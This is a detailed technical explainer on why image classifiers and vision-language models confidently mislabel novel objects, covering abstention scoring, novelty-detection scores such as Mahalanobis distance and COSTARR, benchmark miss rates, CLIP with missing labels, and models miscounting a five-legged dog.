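Suppose 90% of a classifier's training labels are "car" and 10% are "bicycle". If the classifier had to ignore the picture, its best output would be 90% for "car", which gives an average cross-entropy loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for an even split and 0.47 for 99% "car". A classifier that fully reverts to this output therefore labels every sufficiently unusual object "car" with 90% confidence. The weaker a strange object's features become, the closer the output gets to 90% "car", and a confidence cutoff of 80% would accept that label.

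Engineers can change the default by showing the classifier equal numbers of cars and bicycles, or by giving mistakes on bicycles more weight in the loss. In both cases the OCS becomes an even split, but the classifier still has to pick one of the two classes.

Rocha and colleagues warn that a plausible constant output arouses less suspicion than one that is obviously running off the scale. In this example, an engineer checking the records would see "car" at 90%, which looks like an ordinary, slightly uncertain sighting of a car.

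In language models, the default can depend on a narrower set of examples, the ones unfamiliar to the model. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, 2024) gave the language model Llama 2 further training on multiple-choice questions. For questions the model already handled well, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For unfamiliar questions, half the correct answers were B and half were C. On new unfamiliar questions, the trained model's probabilities moved towards half B and half C, not towards the average over all the training questions.

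Many image classifiers also start as networks trained on other data. They might likewise give unfamiliar objects the labels of their hardest training pictures, but the experiment didn't test this. If they do, each label's overall share of the training data would be a poor guide to which label unfamiliar objects get.

### Making caution the default

Reversion can be useful if the default output is a safe one. Kang and colleagues' 2023 paper tests this with a network that may decline to answer. It scores +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the top label has probability p of being right, answering is worth

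p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

on average. That is above zero only if p is greater than 80%.

An ordinary classifier learns only which label is correct. Abstaining is never the correct label in training, so the classifier doesn't learn to abstain, and its default is one of the labels. Kang and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the score for each possible action, including abstaining, and took the action with the highest predicted score.

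With ten equally common classes, any given label is right for 10% of the pictures, so the constant prediction for it is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

The constant prediction for abstaining is 0. If the network ignores its input, abstaining therefore wins by a wide margin.

The reversion doesn't have to be complete for the network to abstain. Suppose the predicted score for the top label starts at +1 for a familiar picture and falls linearly towards −3.5 as pictures become stranger. The score drops below zero after 22% of that fall, and from then on the network abstains.

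Kang and colleagues tested the design on CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS collections. On familiar pictures it scored about as well as an ordinary classifier. As the pictures became more unusual, it abstained more often and scored increasingly better than the ordinary classifier, which almost never abstained. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier that answers only when its confidence is above 80%. The researchers tested a version of this, and it did somewhat better than their design. However, they adjusted its confidence using the unusual test pictures themselves, so it represents an upper limit rather than a practical alternative.

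The design also relies on balanced classes. In the example with 90% cars, the constant prediction for "car" is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = +0.5. Abstaining scores 0, so a network that reverted fully to the constant prediction would answer "car". Abstaining would be the default there only if the penalty for a wrong label were more than 9. A novel object that closely resembles a known class may also get a predicted score near +1, whatever the penalty, because nothing weakens its features.

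The choice of scores has a similar effect on language models. In the multiple-choice experiments, Kang and colleagues gave Llama 2 +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options scores −1.75 on average. As questions became less familiar, the model guessed more often when abstaining also scored −3, and abstained more often when abstaining scored 0.

### Training on noise and adding an extra label

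Hein and colleagues tried to lower confidence directly by adding noise pictures to the training data and training the network to divide its confidence evenly among the labels for them. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. On house numbers it fell from 80% to 33%, but on the unfamiliar objects of CIFAR-100 it hardly changed, from 76.4% to 76.1%. The network had learned to give low confidence on pictures that look like noise, which does little to lower its confidence on pictures of unfamiliar animals.

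A more elaborate version of the training, which searched for the noise pictures that the classifier labeled most confidently, left the figure for CIFAR-100 objects at 76.4%. The theorem still applied, although the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, removed the problem by adding a label for "none of these". An ordinary label of this kind isn't enough, because far away its logit also follows a straight line, and some known class may have a steeper one. Their method, PreLoad, uses the squares of the features in the last layer:

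logit of "none" = w₁g₁² + w₂g₂² + … + b,

where g₁, g₂ and so on are the features, b is a constant and all the weights w are positive. The known classes' logits grow only in proportion to the features. Squares grow faster, so for a ReLU network "none" eventually wins in almost every direction.

The same addition to the toy classifier shows where the guarantee begins. Let the logit of "none" be 0.1c² + 0.1r² − 2, where c is the number of corners and r the curved fraction of the outline. A true square has logits of 4 for "square" and −0.4 for "none", so it keeps its label with 97% confidence. A polygon with thirty corners has logits of 30 and 88, so the classifier labels it "none". But "none" has the higher logit only from twelve corners up, and the classifier still labels the hexagon a "square" with 98.5% confidence. Different weights would move the crossover point, but the theorem doesn't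 determine where it should be.

Rashid and colleagues trained the extra label using 300,000 assorted images as examples of "none". They tested the networks on far-away inputs, which were random noise multiplied by 10,000, and on six unfamiliar sets of valid pictures, including photographs, clothing and noise. The table gives the share of these inputs that each network accepted as known, with its cutoff set to accept 95% of known pictures.

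| Training data and test | Ordinary network | Ordinary "none" label | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, far-away inputs | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, valid pictures | 51.1% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100, far-away inputs | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, valid pictures | 77.2% | 27.5% | 25.9% |

PreLoad rejected every far-away input, as the theory predicts. The ordinary "none" label failed to reject 20% of them on average over five training runs. The reported spread suggests that four runs rejected them all and one rejected nothing.

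The two kinds of "none" label did about equally well on valid pictures, so the improvement over the ordinary network seems to come mainly from the 300,000 extra training images, with the squared features adding little. Another method, which compares an input's features with a statistical model of the training features, also rejected every far-away input but accepted 38% of the valid pictures in the CIFAR-10 test. A perfect score on far-away inputs is therefore a poor guide to how a classifier will treat an ordinary photograph of an unfamiliar object.

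## Can the classifier tell that the object is new?

A classifier can often tell that an object is new if it looks unlike anything in the training data. New objects that resemble a known class are much harder to flag, and are also the most likely to get a confident wrong label. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this problem the "familiarity trap". Researchers disagree about how fixable it is. Some expect better classifiers to be better at detecting novelty too, while others argue that training only on known classes doesn't push a classifier to learn what it needs to detect new ones.

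### Four novelty scores

Engineers can compute the four most common novelty scores from any trained classifier. Three of them use the logits, o₁ to o_q. Maximum softmax probability is simply the classifier's confidence, and the other two are

maximum logit = largest of o₁, …, o_q

energy score = ln(exp(o₁) + … + exp(o_q))

The energy score is the logarithm of the number that softmax divides by. (Many papers put a minus sign in front of it.) A low value on any of the three suggests that the object is new.

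The fourth score, Mahalanobis distance, uses the features z in the layer before the logits. Engineers first compute the average features of each class, μ_c, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the features vary within a class and which ones vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average,

d² = smallest over all classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

and a high value suggests a new object. If the features vary independently, this simply means measuring each difference in standard deviations, squaring it and adding up the results.

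To calculate a Mahalanobis distance for the toy classifier of squares and circles, suppose the drawings vary a little, so that within each class the corner measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the curved fraction has one of 0.1. A hexagon has two more corners than the average square, which is four standard deviations, so its d² is 16.

| Shape | Confidence | Largest logit | Energy score | d² |
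|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average square or circle (known) | 98.2% | 4 | 4.02 | 0 |
| Triangle | 95.3% | 3 | 3.05 | 4 |
| Hexagon | 99.8% | 6 | 6.00 | 16 |
| Half-disc | 60.9% | 2.44 | 2.94 | 31 |
| Ellipse | 98.2% | 4 | 4.02 | 0 |
| Flower outline | 98.2% | 8 | 8.02 | 164 |

The three logit-based scores are lower for the triangle and the half-disc than for an average known shape, so they can flag both as new. They fail on the hexagon and the flower, whose extra corners raise the logits. Mahalanobis distance easily detects these two because it counts a difference from the class average in either direction. None of the scores can detect the ellipse, because its features are the same as a circle's.

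Softmax confidence and the largest logit can rank objects differently, because softmax uses only the differences between logits. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) recommends the largest logit because novel objects tend to produce weaker features, and softmax hides much of that difference.

### Missed objects and false alarms

To flag new objects using the score, someone has to set a threshold. If the toy classifier's squares and circles follow a normal distribution, the share of them with d² above a threshold t is exp(−t/2). A threshold of 6 catches the hexagon but misses the triangle, and it falsely flags 5% of squares and circles. Catching the triangle requires a threshold below 4, which falsely flags at least 13.5% of squares and circles.

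Researchers usually fix the false alarm rate, the share of known objects flagged as new, at 5% and report the share of novel objects that the detector still accepts as known. They call this second figure FPR@95, though "miss rate" is clearer. Engineers can set the threshold using only pictures of known kinds of object, since it just has to accept 95% of them. Those pictures aren't enough to calculate the miss rate, because it depends on which novel objects the detector encounters.

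### Missing the familiar or noticing the new

A novel object usually lowers the largest logit, even though the network has no features designed to detect such objects. According to the familiarity hypothesis, proposed in 2022, this happens because the object lacks familiar features, so detectors respond to that absence and hardly at all to the presence of new features.

Many features are strong only when the picture contains a pattern the network has learned. A new kind of object contains fewer of these patterns, so its logits tend to be lower. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, about ten features on average exceeded a fixed level for pictures of those classes, compared with about six for pictures of the other four.

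If the hypothesis is right, a detector would raise a false alarm when something hides the familiar parts of a known object, such as when a tarpaulin covers half a car. It would miss a novel object with enough familiar parts, so a homemade vehicle with ordinary wheels and headlights might pass as a car. It would also miss a novel object that appears in the same picture as a familiar one, because the familiar one keeps the largest logit high.

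The researchers who proposed the hypothesis tested the first of these predictions. They trained a network on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and treated seven others as new. When they used the largest logit to tell new objects from known ones, the AUROC was 0.67. It fell to 0.54, close to guessing, when they blurred the known objects and left the new ones sharp.

They also found that training on extra categories helps the network detect novel objects. In a test with ten known and ten novel categories, training the network on 80 further categories raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89, even though the score used only the logits of the original ten. The extra categories seem to have given the network more specialised features, which novel objects were less likely to activate by accident.

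Their prediction that the largest logit would detect novelty better than Mahalanobis distance has held up less well. They reasoned that the largest logit uses only the features that matter for a class, while Mahalanobis distance uses them all. In their own tests the largest logit did better, by 0.88 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark built from ImageNet's own validation pictures, compared 21 scores and found that a version of Mahalanobis distance was the best, or within 2.3 points of the best, for every network. Some newer versions rescale the features first, which may account for part of the change. The result also suggests that the features of newer networks contain evidence of novelty that the logits leave out.

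Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, tried to measure new features directly. They used a type of network whose whole calculation for a given picture reduces to a single set of weights, which line up with the parts of the picture that influenced the output. Their novelty score is

1 − cos(angle between the weights and the picture),

so it is high when the network's calculation leaves much of the picture unexplained. They add this to a familiarity-based score. In one of their examples, rockets are normal and airplanes are new. The familiarity score misses some airplanes because their features are close to those of rockets, and the combined score catches more of them.

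On difficult tests, the combined score missed up to 40% fewer anomalies than the best earlier method. Averaged over eight collections, though, AUROC rose only from about 0.94 to 0.95. Each test also had just one normal class, so the results don't show how the method would work in a classifier with a thousand labels.

### Evidence that the last layer discards

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose the attenuation hypothesis, which holds that classifiers lose evidence of novelty when they turn features into logits. Many of the weights for any one class are close to zero, because features that identify other classes would interfere with recognizing it. An unknown object may have strong features that real members of the class lack, but those features hardly affect the logit because their weights are near zero.

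The half-disc in the toy example shows the effect. It has a curved fraction of 0.61 and two corners, which are the clearest sign that it is not a circle. The "circle" logit is four times the curved fraction plus zero times the number of corners, so it is 2.44 whether the shape has two corners or none.

COSTARR puts this evidence back in four steps:

1. It finds the label with the largest logit and rescales that logit to between 0 and 1, using the range of logits seen in training.
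2. It lists the object's features, followed by the same features multiplied by that label's weights.
3. It compares this double list with the average list for training pictures of the class, using the cosine of the angle between them, and rescales the result to between 0 and 1.
4. It multiplies the results of steps 1 and 3. A low score suggests a new object.

For the half-disc, the rescaled logit is 2.44/4, or 0.61. Its double list is (2, 0.61, 0, 2.44) and a circle's is (0, 1, 0, 4), which gives a similarity of 0.89 and a final score of 0.54. A true circle scores 1. If COSTARR used only the weighted features, the similarity would be 1, because the zero weight removes the corners. The method still misses the hexagon, which also scores 1, because the hexagon's list points in the same direction as a square's and the cosine ignores length.

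Rabinowitz and colleagues tested a real network by comparing pictures of one ImageNet class with pictures of new kinds of object that the network had given the same label. The average logits were close, at 8.96 for the known class and 8.14 for the new objects. The average COSTARR scores were further apart, at 0.65 and 0.37.

Researchers tested COSTARR on five ImageNet networks and four collections of novel pictures. They chose a threshold for each method using separate pictures, then measured overall accuracy on a mixture of known and novel ones. COSTARR was the most accurate method in all 20 combinations of network and collection. On NINCO, a collection checked to exclude known objects, it beat a confidence threshold by 1.8 to 4.4 percentage points. The largest gain, from 74.4% to 78.8%, came with the strongest network.

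The gain over PostMax, the best earlier method, was less even, from 0.1 to 7 points on NINCO. PostMax divides the largest logit by the overall size of the features, on the grounds that this size is larger for novel objects. Vaze and colleagues had reported that it was smaller for novel objects in the networks they studied. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that neither pattern is reliable, so COSTARR compares each object with the average for its assigned label.

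Their further tests support one half of the attenuation hypothesis better than the other. The features contain evidence that the logits discard, but adding the weighted features made little difference on the newer networks. A version that used only the unweighted features did almost as well on those networks, scoring 0.809 on NINCO with the strongest one, compared with 0.812 for the full method. These scores measure the trade-off between labelling known objects correctly and rejecting novel ones, over all thresholds.

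### Are these methods answering the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment of this kind can solve the problem. Logit-based scores measure how unsure a classifier is about which known label to give, and distance-based scores measure how unusual the object's features are. An object from a new category can have familiar features and receive a confident label, so both kinds of score can miss it.

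In their simplest example, they trained a network to label photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs "truck" about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

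Li and colleagues found similar failures in networks trained on ImageNet, which need much finer features than a three-class network because they must distinguish more than a hundred breeds of dog. The logit-based scores did no better than chance on pictures of striped surfaces, which the networks often labelled with high confidence. The scores also gave false alarms on pictures of several known objects, where the right label is unclear even though nothing is new. When Li and colleagues used only these pictures as the known ones, the AUROC was about 0.6.

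They also measured miss rates for 14 networks on three collections of novel pictures. When they used confidence as the score, the average miss rate was 66.5%.

To estimate how much of the error is unavoidable, Li and colleagues built an "oracle", a detector trained with examples of the novel objects, which a real detector would not have. They trained a simple linear classifier on features from an ImageNet network to separate pictures of known objects from pictures of novel ones, then tested it on further pictures from the same two groups. Where even the oracle fails, they conclude that the features of known and novel objects are indistinguishable, so no method based on those features could succeed.

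Other errors come from irrelevant features. A network may have thousands of features, but only a few separate the known classes from a given set of novel objects. Mahalanobis distance uses all of them, so irrelevant differences can outweigh the useful ones. Li and colleagues pooled known and novel pictures and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which their features varied most. When they recalculated the distance using the best-performing number of these directions, the AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average.

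Suppose the ordinary distance has an AUROC of 0.75, the distance with selected directions 0.86, and the oracle 0.93. Under this analysis, indistinguishable features account for 0.07 of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 and irrelevant features account for 0.11, with 0.07 left over. For the two vision transformers (a newer type of network) in the main test, irrelevant features explained nearly all of the gap between the ordinary distance and the oracle.

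Engineers can't easily remove irrelevant features, because they don't know in advance which ones are irrelevant. Directions chosen to detect one collection of novel objects made detection worse for plants, animals and textures.

The oracle's limit is only an estimate. The true share of unavoidable errors could be lower, because the oracle separates the two groups with a flat boundary and a curved one might do better. It could also be higher, because the known and novel pictures came from different collections, and the oracle may have learned differences in photographic style that are unrelated to novelty.

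In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved more generally that no method can guarantee better than random performance without assumptions about which novel inputs matter. The toy classifier's confidence score shows why, with an AUROC of 1 on triangles and 0 on hexagons. Engineers usually need a detector to work only on the objects their system will meet, and the theorem doesn't settle whether such a detector exists.

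### Extra training pictures, ensembles and larger networks

Outlier exposure is a common remedy that works like Hein and colleagues' training on noise, but with an assortment of other pictures. The training loss is

loss on known pictures + α × loss on outliers,

where the target for each outlier is an even split between the labels and α sets how much the outliers count. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on most collections of novel objects. The cost was accuracy on known objects that looked different from the training pictures, which fell by more than 10%. A classifier that has learned to be unsure about unusual pictures may also be unsure about a familiar object in fog.

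The benefit depends on the choice of outliers. In *AOE* (2026), a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.999 on pictures from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, but only 0.77 to 0.84 on five other collections. The outliers in this standard set-up usually come from a related part of TinyImageNet, which probably explains the near-perfect score.

An extra label for unknown objects has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". It correctly labeled bottles and cans as unknown because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

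Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition*, object that a single "unknown" class groups unfamiliar animals with unfamiliar vehicles. They give each known class its own artificial "unknown" class, made by blending a picture from the known class with the average of pictures from the other classes. On a standard test with TinyImageNet, this method reached an AUROC of 0.836, barely above the 0.830 that Vaze and colleagues had reached by using a well-trained classifier's largest logit as the score.

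Another method is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an object is new. The disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which of several possible models is right. In a 2025 critique, Li and colleagues point out that this uncertainty shrinks as training data grow. With unlimited pictures of cats and trucks, it could disappear, although dogs would still be new. They trained a last layer that estimates its own uncertainty, and found that detection got worse as they added data.

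That experiment is weaker evidence against ensembles of separately trained networks, because its models all shared one fixed set of features, while separate networks can learn different ones. More data from the known classes won't always determine how a network labels new objects. For example, two equally good rules label the half-disc differently. An ensemble would detect that the half-disc is new if its members had learned different rules, but not if they had all learned the same one.

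Larger networks trained on more pictures do better, but the improvement is slow. The largest network that Li and colleagues tested had learned its features from a huge collection of internet images. Even so, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect, for separating ImageNet's classes from other categories in the wider ImageNet collection.

Replacing the classifier with a model that estimates how probable each picture is may not solve the problem, because a rare picture can show a familiar kind of object. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If the model learns how common each breed is, any one dog may appear a hundred times less probable than any one cat, although both animals are familiar. In one of their tests, a modern image generator used to estimate probability did very badly at detecting textures and fairly well on plants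 and animals.

### Better classifiers usually detect novelty better

The main reason for optimism is that classifiers that label known objects more accurately also tend to detect new ones better. Vaze and colleagues trained classifiers on some of the classes in several standard collections, treated the rest as new, and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting the new ones.

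Much of the apparent progress in novelty detection seems to have come from better training of the underlying classifier. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 new ones, the published AUROC for a confidence score was 0.577. Vaze and colleagues raised it to 0.827 with the same confidence score, through longer training and other standard improvements. The best specialised method at the time had reached 0.793. Using the largest logit as the score instead added only 0.003 to the 0.827.

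The relationship is looser for large networks of different designs. On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for novel categories similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar categories. In their 2025 critique, Li and colleagues examined 54 ImageNet networks and found that results varied more once accuracy passed about 75%. Above that level, results depended heavily on the pictures used in earlier training. Some of the best networks had already trained on a larger ImageNet collection that included the supposedly novel categories.

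Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to test whether classifiers detect new categories rather than differences in picture style. They sorted the novel categories by similarity to known ones, treating the more similar ones as harder. They measured similarity by shared visual attributes for birds, cars and aircraft, and by distance in the category tree for ImageNet. AUROC was 0.88 on the easier birds and 0.79 on the harder ones when the largest logit was used as the score. The harder ImageNet categories lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.06, while increasing the number of novel categories from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.006. A test therefore becomes harder mainly when its new objects resemble known ones, and the openness formula doesn't account for this resemblance.

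### How well do current detectors work?

*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) gives results for ConvNeXt V2-B, a network trained first on the larger ImageNet collection and then on the standard thousand classes. The miss rates use a threshold that accepts 95% of known pictures.

| Novel pictures | AUROC, confidence | Missed, confidence | Missed, largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories similar to known ones | 0.82 | 62% | 53% |
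| Textures | 0.85 | 49% | 41% |
| NINCO, hand-checked novel objects | 0.88 | 45% | 35% |
| OpenImage-O, varied photographs | 0.94 | 26% | 18% |
| iNaturalist, mostly plants | 0.98 | 11% | 6% |

At this threshold, a detector with an AUROC of 0.82 still misses most of the novel objects. Switching to the largest logit raises AUROC by about 0.02 at most but cuts the miss rate by 5 to 10 percentage points. Someone choosing a detector for a product should therefore compare miss rates at the false-alarm rate they can accept.

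The same network design can also give very different results. In their 2025 critique, Li and colleagues report a miss rate of 60% for ConvNeXt V2-B on pictures from iNaturalist, compared with 11% here. Both tests used confidence as the score, but they may have used different iNaturalist pictures, and the networks may have had different earlier training.

Some of the recorded misses are mistakes in the test. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite a check which found that more than 40% of the ImageNet pictures used as novel objects overlapped with the known classes. A detector that accepts a picture of a known object is right, but the test counts it as a miss. Suppose 40% of the pictures in the table's first row show known objects, and the detector accepts 95% of those. They account for 38 percentage points of the 62% miss rate. The remaining 24 points come from the 60% of pictures that are truly novel,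 so the detector misses 24 out of every 60 novel pictures, or 40%.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports that cleaning 11 older test sets lowered the average miss rate from 22.6% to 12.2%. Its own pictures were much harder, with a lowest miss rate of 64.4% across all combinations of network and score. These pictures come from the same source as the pictures of known kinds, so detectors presumably can't rely on differences between collections, as they sometimes can on other tests.

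The best score depends on the type of network and what the score is meant to detect. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on networks trained on four collections of small photographs. In an older type of network, the largest logit and the energy score did best on new objects similar to the known classes, while scores based on distances and angles between features did better on less similar objects. In vision transformers, the best scores often measured how much of an object's features could not be reconstructed from the main patterns in the training data. Simple probability scores were best at detecting mistakes on known classes in both types of network.

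An engineer may not know how strange future objects will be, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to choose scores using only the trained network. They measured how tightly the features of each class cluster and how well the clusters line up with the final weights. A simple model used these measurements to shortlist about eight scores. When they moved from one older type of network to a related one, the gap between the best shortlisted score and the ideal choice was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the best single fixed score.

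That comparison favours the shortlist because the engineer would still have to guess which of the eight to use. Random shortlists of the same length also did better than the fixed score, with a shortfall roughly 30% to 60% smaller. On 47 ImageNet networks, the predicted shortlists did no better than random ones.

### What is an imperfect alarm worth?

How useful an alarm is depends on how the system responds to it. When new objects are rare, most alarms are false. If a car braked hard at every alarm, the detector would do more harm than good.

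The same detector could help choose which pictures a person should check. Suppose it misses 62% of novel objects and flags 5% of known ones, and ten out of 10,000 pictures show something new. A reviewer who looks at the roughly 500 flagged pictures will find about four new objects, while a random sample of the same size would probably contain one or none. Engineers could then add the new objects to the training data. A minor precaution, such as slowing down slightly, may also be worthwhile despite many false alarms if a missed object could cause a crash.

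Some false alarms are useful. COSTARR tends to give low scores to known objects that the classifier has mislabelled, and Rabinowitz and colleagues note that rejecting these may be an advantage. For someone who wants to avoid acting on wrong labels, it matters little whether a label was wrong because the object was new or because it was badly lit.

The main danger is relying too much on the novelty detector. Vaze and colleagues warn that progress in detecting novelty could make engineers complacent about their training data, and they advise against depending on these detectors alone. An engineer who leaves trailers out of the training data because the detector will flag them is assuming that trailers look different enough from trucks to be flagged.

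## Do models that accept any label in words still mistake the new for the familiar?

Vision-language models learn from pictures together with text, so they can take labels in ordinary words. Engineers who forgot trailers can add the label "trailer" without collecting pictures or retraining the model. But many of these models still pick one phrase from a list that somebody wrote, and an object missing from the list gets the closest wrong phrase. Other models generate their own descriptions without a list, but they still mistake the unusual for the familiar, for example by counting four legs on a dog that has five.

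### Choosing the closest phrase

The best-known model that works from a list of phrases is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. One of its two networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a phrase into an embedding of the same length. Training adjusts both networks until a picture's embedding points in nearly the same direction as its caption's embedding and away from the embeddings of other captions.

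To use CLIP as a classifier, an engineer writes a query list with one phrase for each label, such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP measures the similarity between the picture and each phrase by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings,

sᵢ = v · tᵢ / (|v| |tᵢ|),

where v is the picture's embedding and tᵢ is the embedding of phrase i. The phrase with the highest similarity becomes the label. For probabilities, CLIP multiplies the similarities by 100 and applies softmax.

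Suppose the query list has three phrases, for cars, bicycles and pedestrians, and the picture shows a sofa on the road. With made-up but realistic similarities, the result might be:

| Phrase | Similarity | Probability, three phrases | Probability, "sofa" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a car" | 0.22 | 93.6% | 0.1% |
| "a photo of a bicycle" | 0.19 | 4.7% | Under 0.1% |
| "a photo of a pedestrian" | 0.18 | 1.7% | Under 0.1% |
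| "a photo of a sofa" | 0.29 | Not on the list | 99.9% |

CLIP's training data must have included many sofas, and it picks the right phrase for the sofa when the query list includes it. Without that phrase, it labels the sofa "car" with 94% confidence. CLIP has to choose among the phrases on the list, just as an ordinary classifier has to choose among the classes it was trained on.

### Leaving the right phrase off the list

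Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested whether low confidence reveals a model's errors when the correct label is missing. They showed six models, including CLIP, the same 50,000 ImageNet pictures twice. The first time, the models chose from all 1,000 class names. The second time, each picture's correct name was removed, so the models had to choose from the other 999, and any choice counted as an error.

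Simple confidence measures mostly failed to separate correct answers from wrong ones. With a cutoff that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first round, only about half of the accepted answers were correct. The published counts imply that between 53% and 69% of the wrong answers also passed, even with the best simple measure for each model. A cutoff strict enough to make 95% of accepted answers correct rejected almost 90% of the correct ones, even in the best case.

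For CLIP, a cutoff on similarity worked less well than one on softmax confidence, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.80. A similarity cutoff could help in the sofa example, where the similarity of 0.22 for "car" is well below the 0.29 for "sofa". But perhaps some pictures have low similarity to every phrase, including the right one.

The test is harsher than the sofa example, because removing "beagle" from ImageNet's names leaves more than a hundred other dog breeds that a model could mistake a beagle for. ImageNet also has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", so a few of the supposed errors are correct answers. The results are probably a better guide to how models label lookalikes than to how they label objects that resemble nothing on the list.

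CLIP compares each phrase with the picture separately, so adding "none of these" to the list doesn't give it a label that means "anything except a car, a bicycle or a pedestrian". The embedding of "none of these" is the same whatever the other phrases are. Miller and colleagues instead added nonsense words such as "braxl" and treated a picture as unknown if one of them was the closest match.

With 2,500 nonsense words, the model ImageBind made about 22,900 errors in the second round instead of 50,000. But its accuracy with the full list of names fell from 76.8% to 68.4%, because some familiar objects also matched nonsense words best. CLIP's errors fell only to about 35,100, and its accuracy dropped from 62.1% to 57.3%. The errors removed were mainly ones CLIP had made with low confidence. Using random embeddings in place of words gave more erratic results. For the model SigLIP, they removed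 over 95% of the errors but cut accuracy from 75.7% to 21.1%.

Listing every noun in the dictionary might not prevent these mistakes, because each extra name is another possible wrong match for every picture. When Miller and colleagues added names of things related to ImageNet's classes, the models became less accurate and worse at rejecting objects whose names were still not on the list.

Open-vocabulary detectors make the same comparison for each region of a picture, so they can look for anything an engineer names. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) says that vision-language models have widened the range of things detectors can find, but that they still need considerable work on locating and outlining objects precisely.

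Miller and colleagues tested seven of these detectors on photographs of everyday scenes, again removing the names of the objects in each picture. The detectors made roughly 20 to 300 errors per picture. With a cutoff that kept 95% of correct detections, at most 22% of the accepted detections were correct. Most of the detectors had a built-in option for "none of the listed objects". ViLD, which uses the word "background" for this, made exactly as many errors as a detector with no such option. Adding 100 random embeddings to another detector, Detic, eliminated its errors but also reduced its correct detections from 14,670 to 371.

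### Letting the model choose the words

*Towards Open-Ended Visual Recognition with Large Language Model* (2023) distinguishes open-vocabulary models, which need a list of names when used, from open-ended ones, which write the name themselves. Chatbots that accept pictures are open-ended, so they can answer "sofa" even if nobody listed it as a possible name.

Naming freely can also help with familiar objects. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) compared free naming with choosing from a list on ImageNet pictures. Qwen3-VL got 68.7% right when naming freely and 63.9% when choosing from the list, while InternVL3.5 did better with the list, at 64.1% against 59.2%. LLaVA-OV got 62% right when naming freely and 43.4% with the list, but about half of that gap disappeared when the researchers matched its off-list answers to the nearest listed name instead of marking them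 wrong.

A self-driving car would need a similar matching step, because its planning software has rules for a limited number of kinds of object. If the model writes "sofa" and the rules cover only cars, bicycles and pedestrians, other software has to convert "sofa" into one of those three or treat it as unknown. Letting the model name objects freely therefore moves the forced choice to a later stage, although "sofa" provides much more useful information at that stage than a wrong label would.

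### The five-legged dog

A model that can answer in any words can still make mistakes because of what it has learned about familiar things. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested this by changing one detail of something well known and asking models to count. They used an image generator to add a leg to 91 kinds of animal, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They also altered the logos of shoe and car brands, national flags, chess positions and game boards. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

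Five leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17% overall, 2% for the animals and 6% for the logos. Yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing scores 50%, raised the overall average. Without them, it was 11%.

About 76% of the models' answers on altered pictures matched the familiar version, such as four legs for a five-legged puma. The models were right only 25% of the time on direct questions about the alteration, such as whether an animal with an extra leg had the usual number.

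A simple classifier trained on features from the models' vision networks counted the legs correctly 95% of the time, so those features contained information about the extra legs that the rest of each model didn't use. Removing the background raised accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of familiar answers from 76% to 35%, which suggests that the background helps trigger the familiar answer.

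These tests show that when a model recognises something, it may report details it learned in training rather than those in the image. If a new object resembles a familiar one, the model is therefore likely to miss the details that set it apart. Because a five-legged dog is still a dog, the tests don't show how models name an entirely new kind of object.

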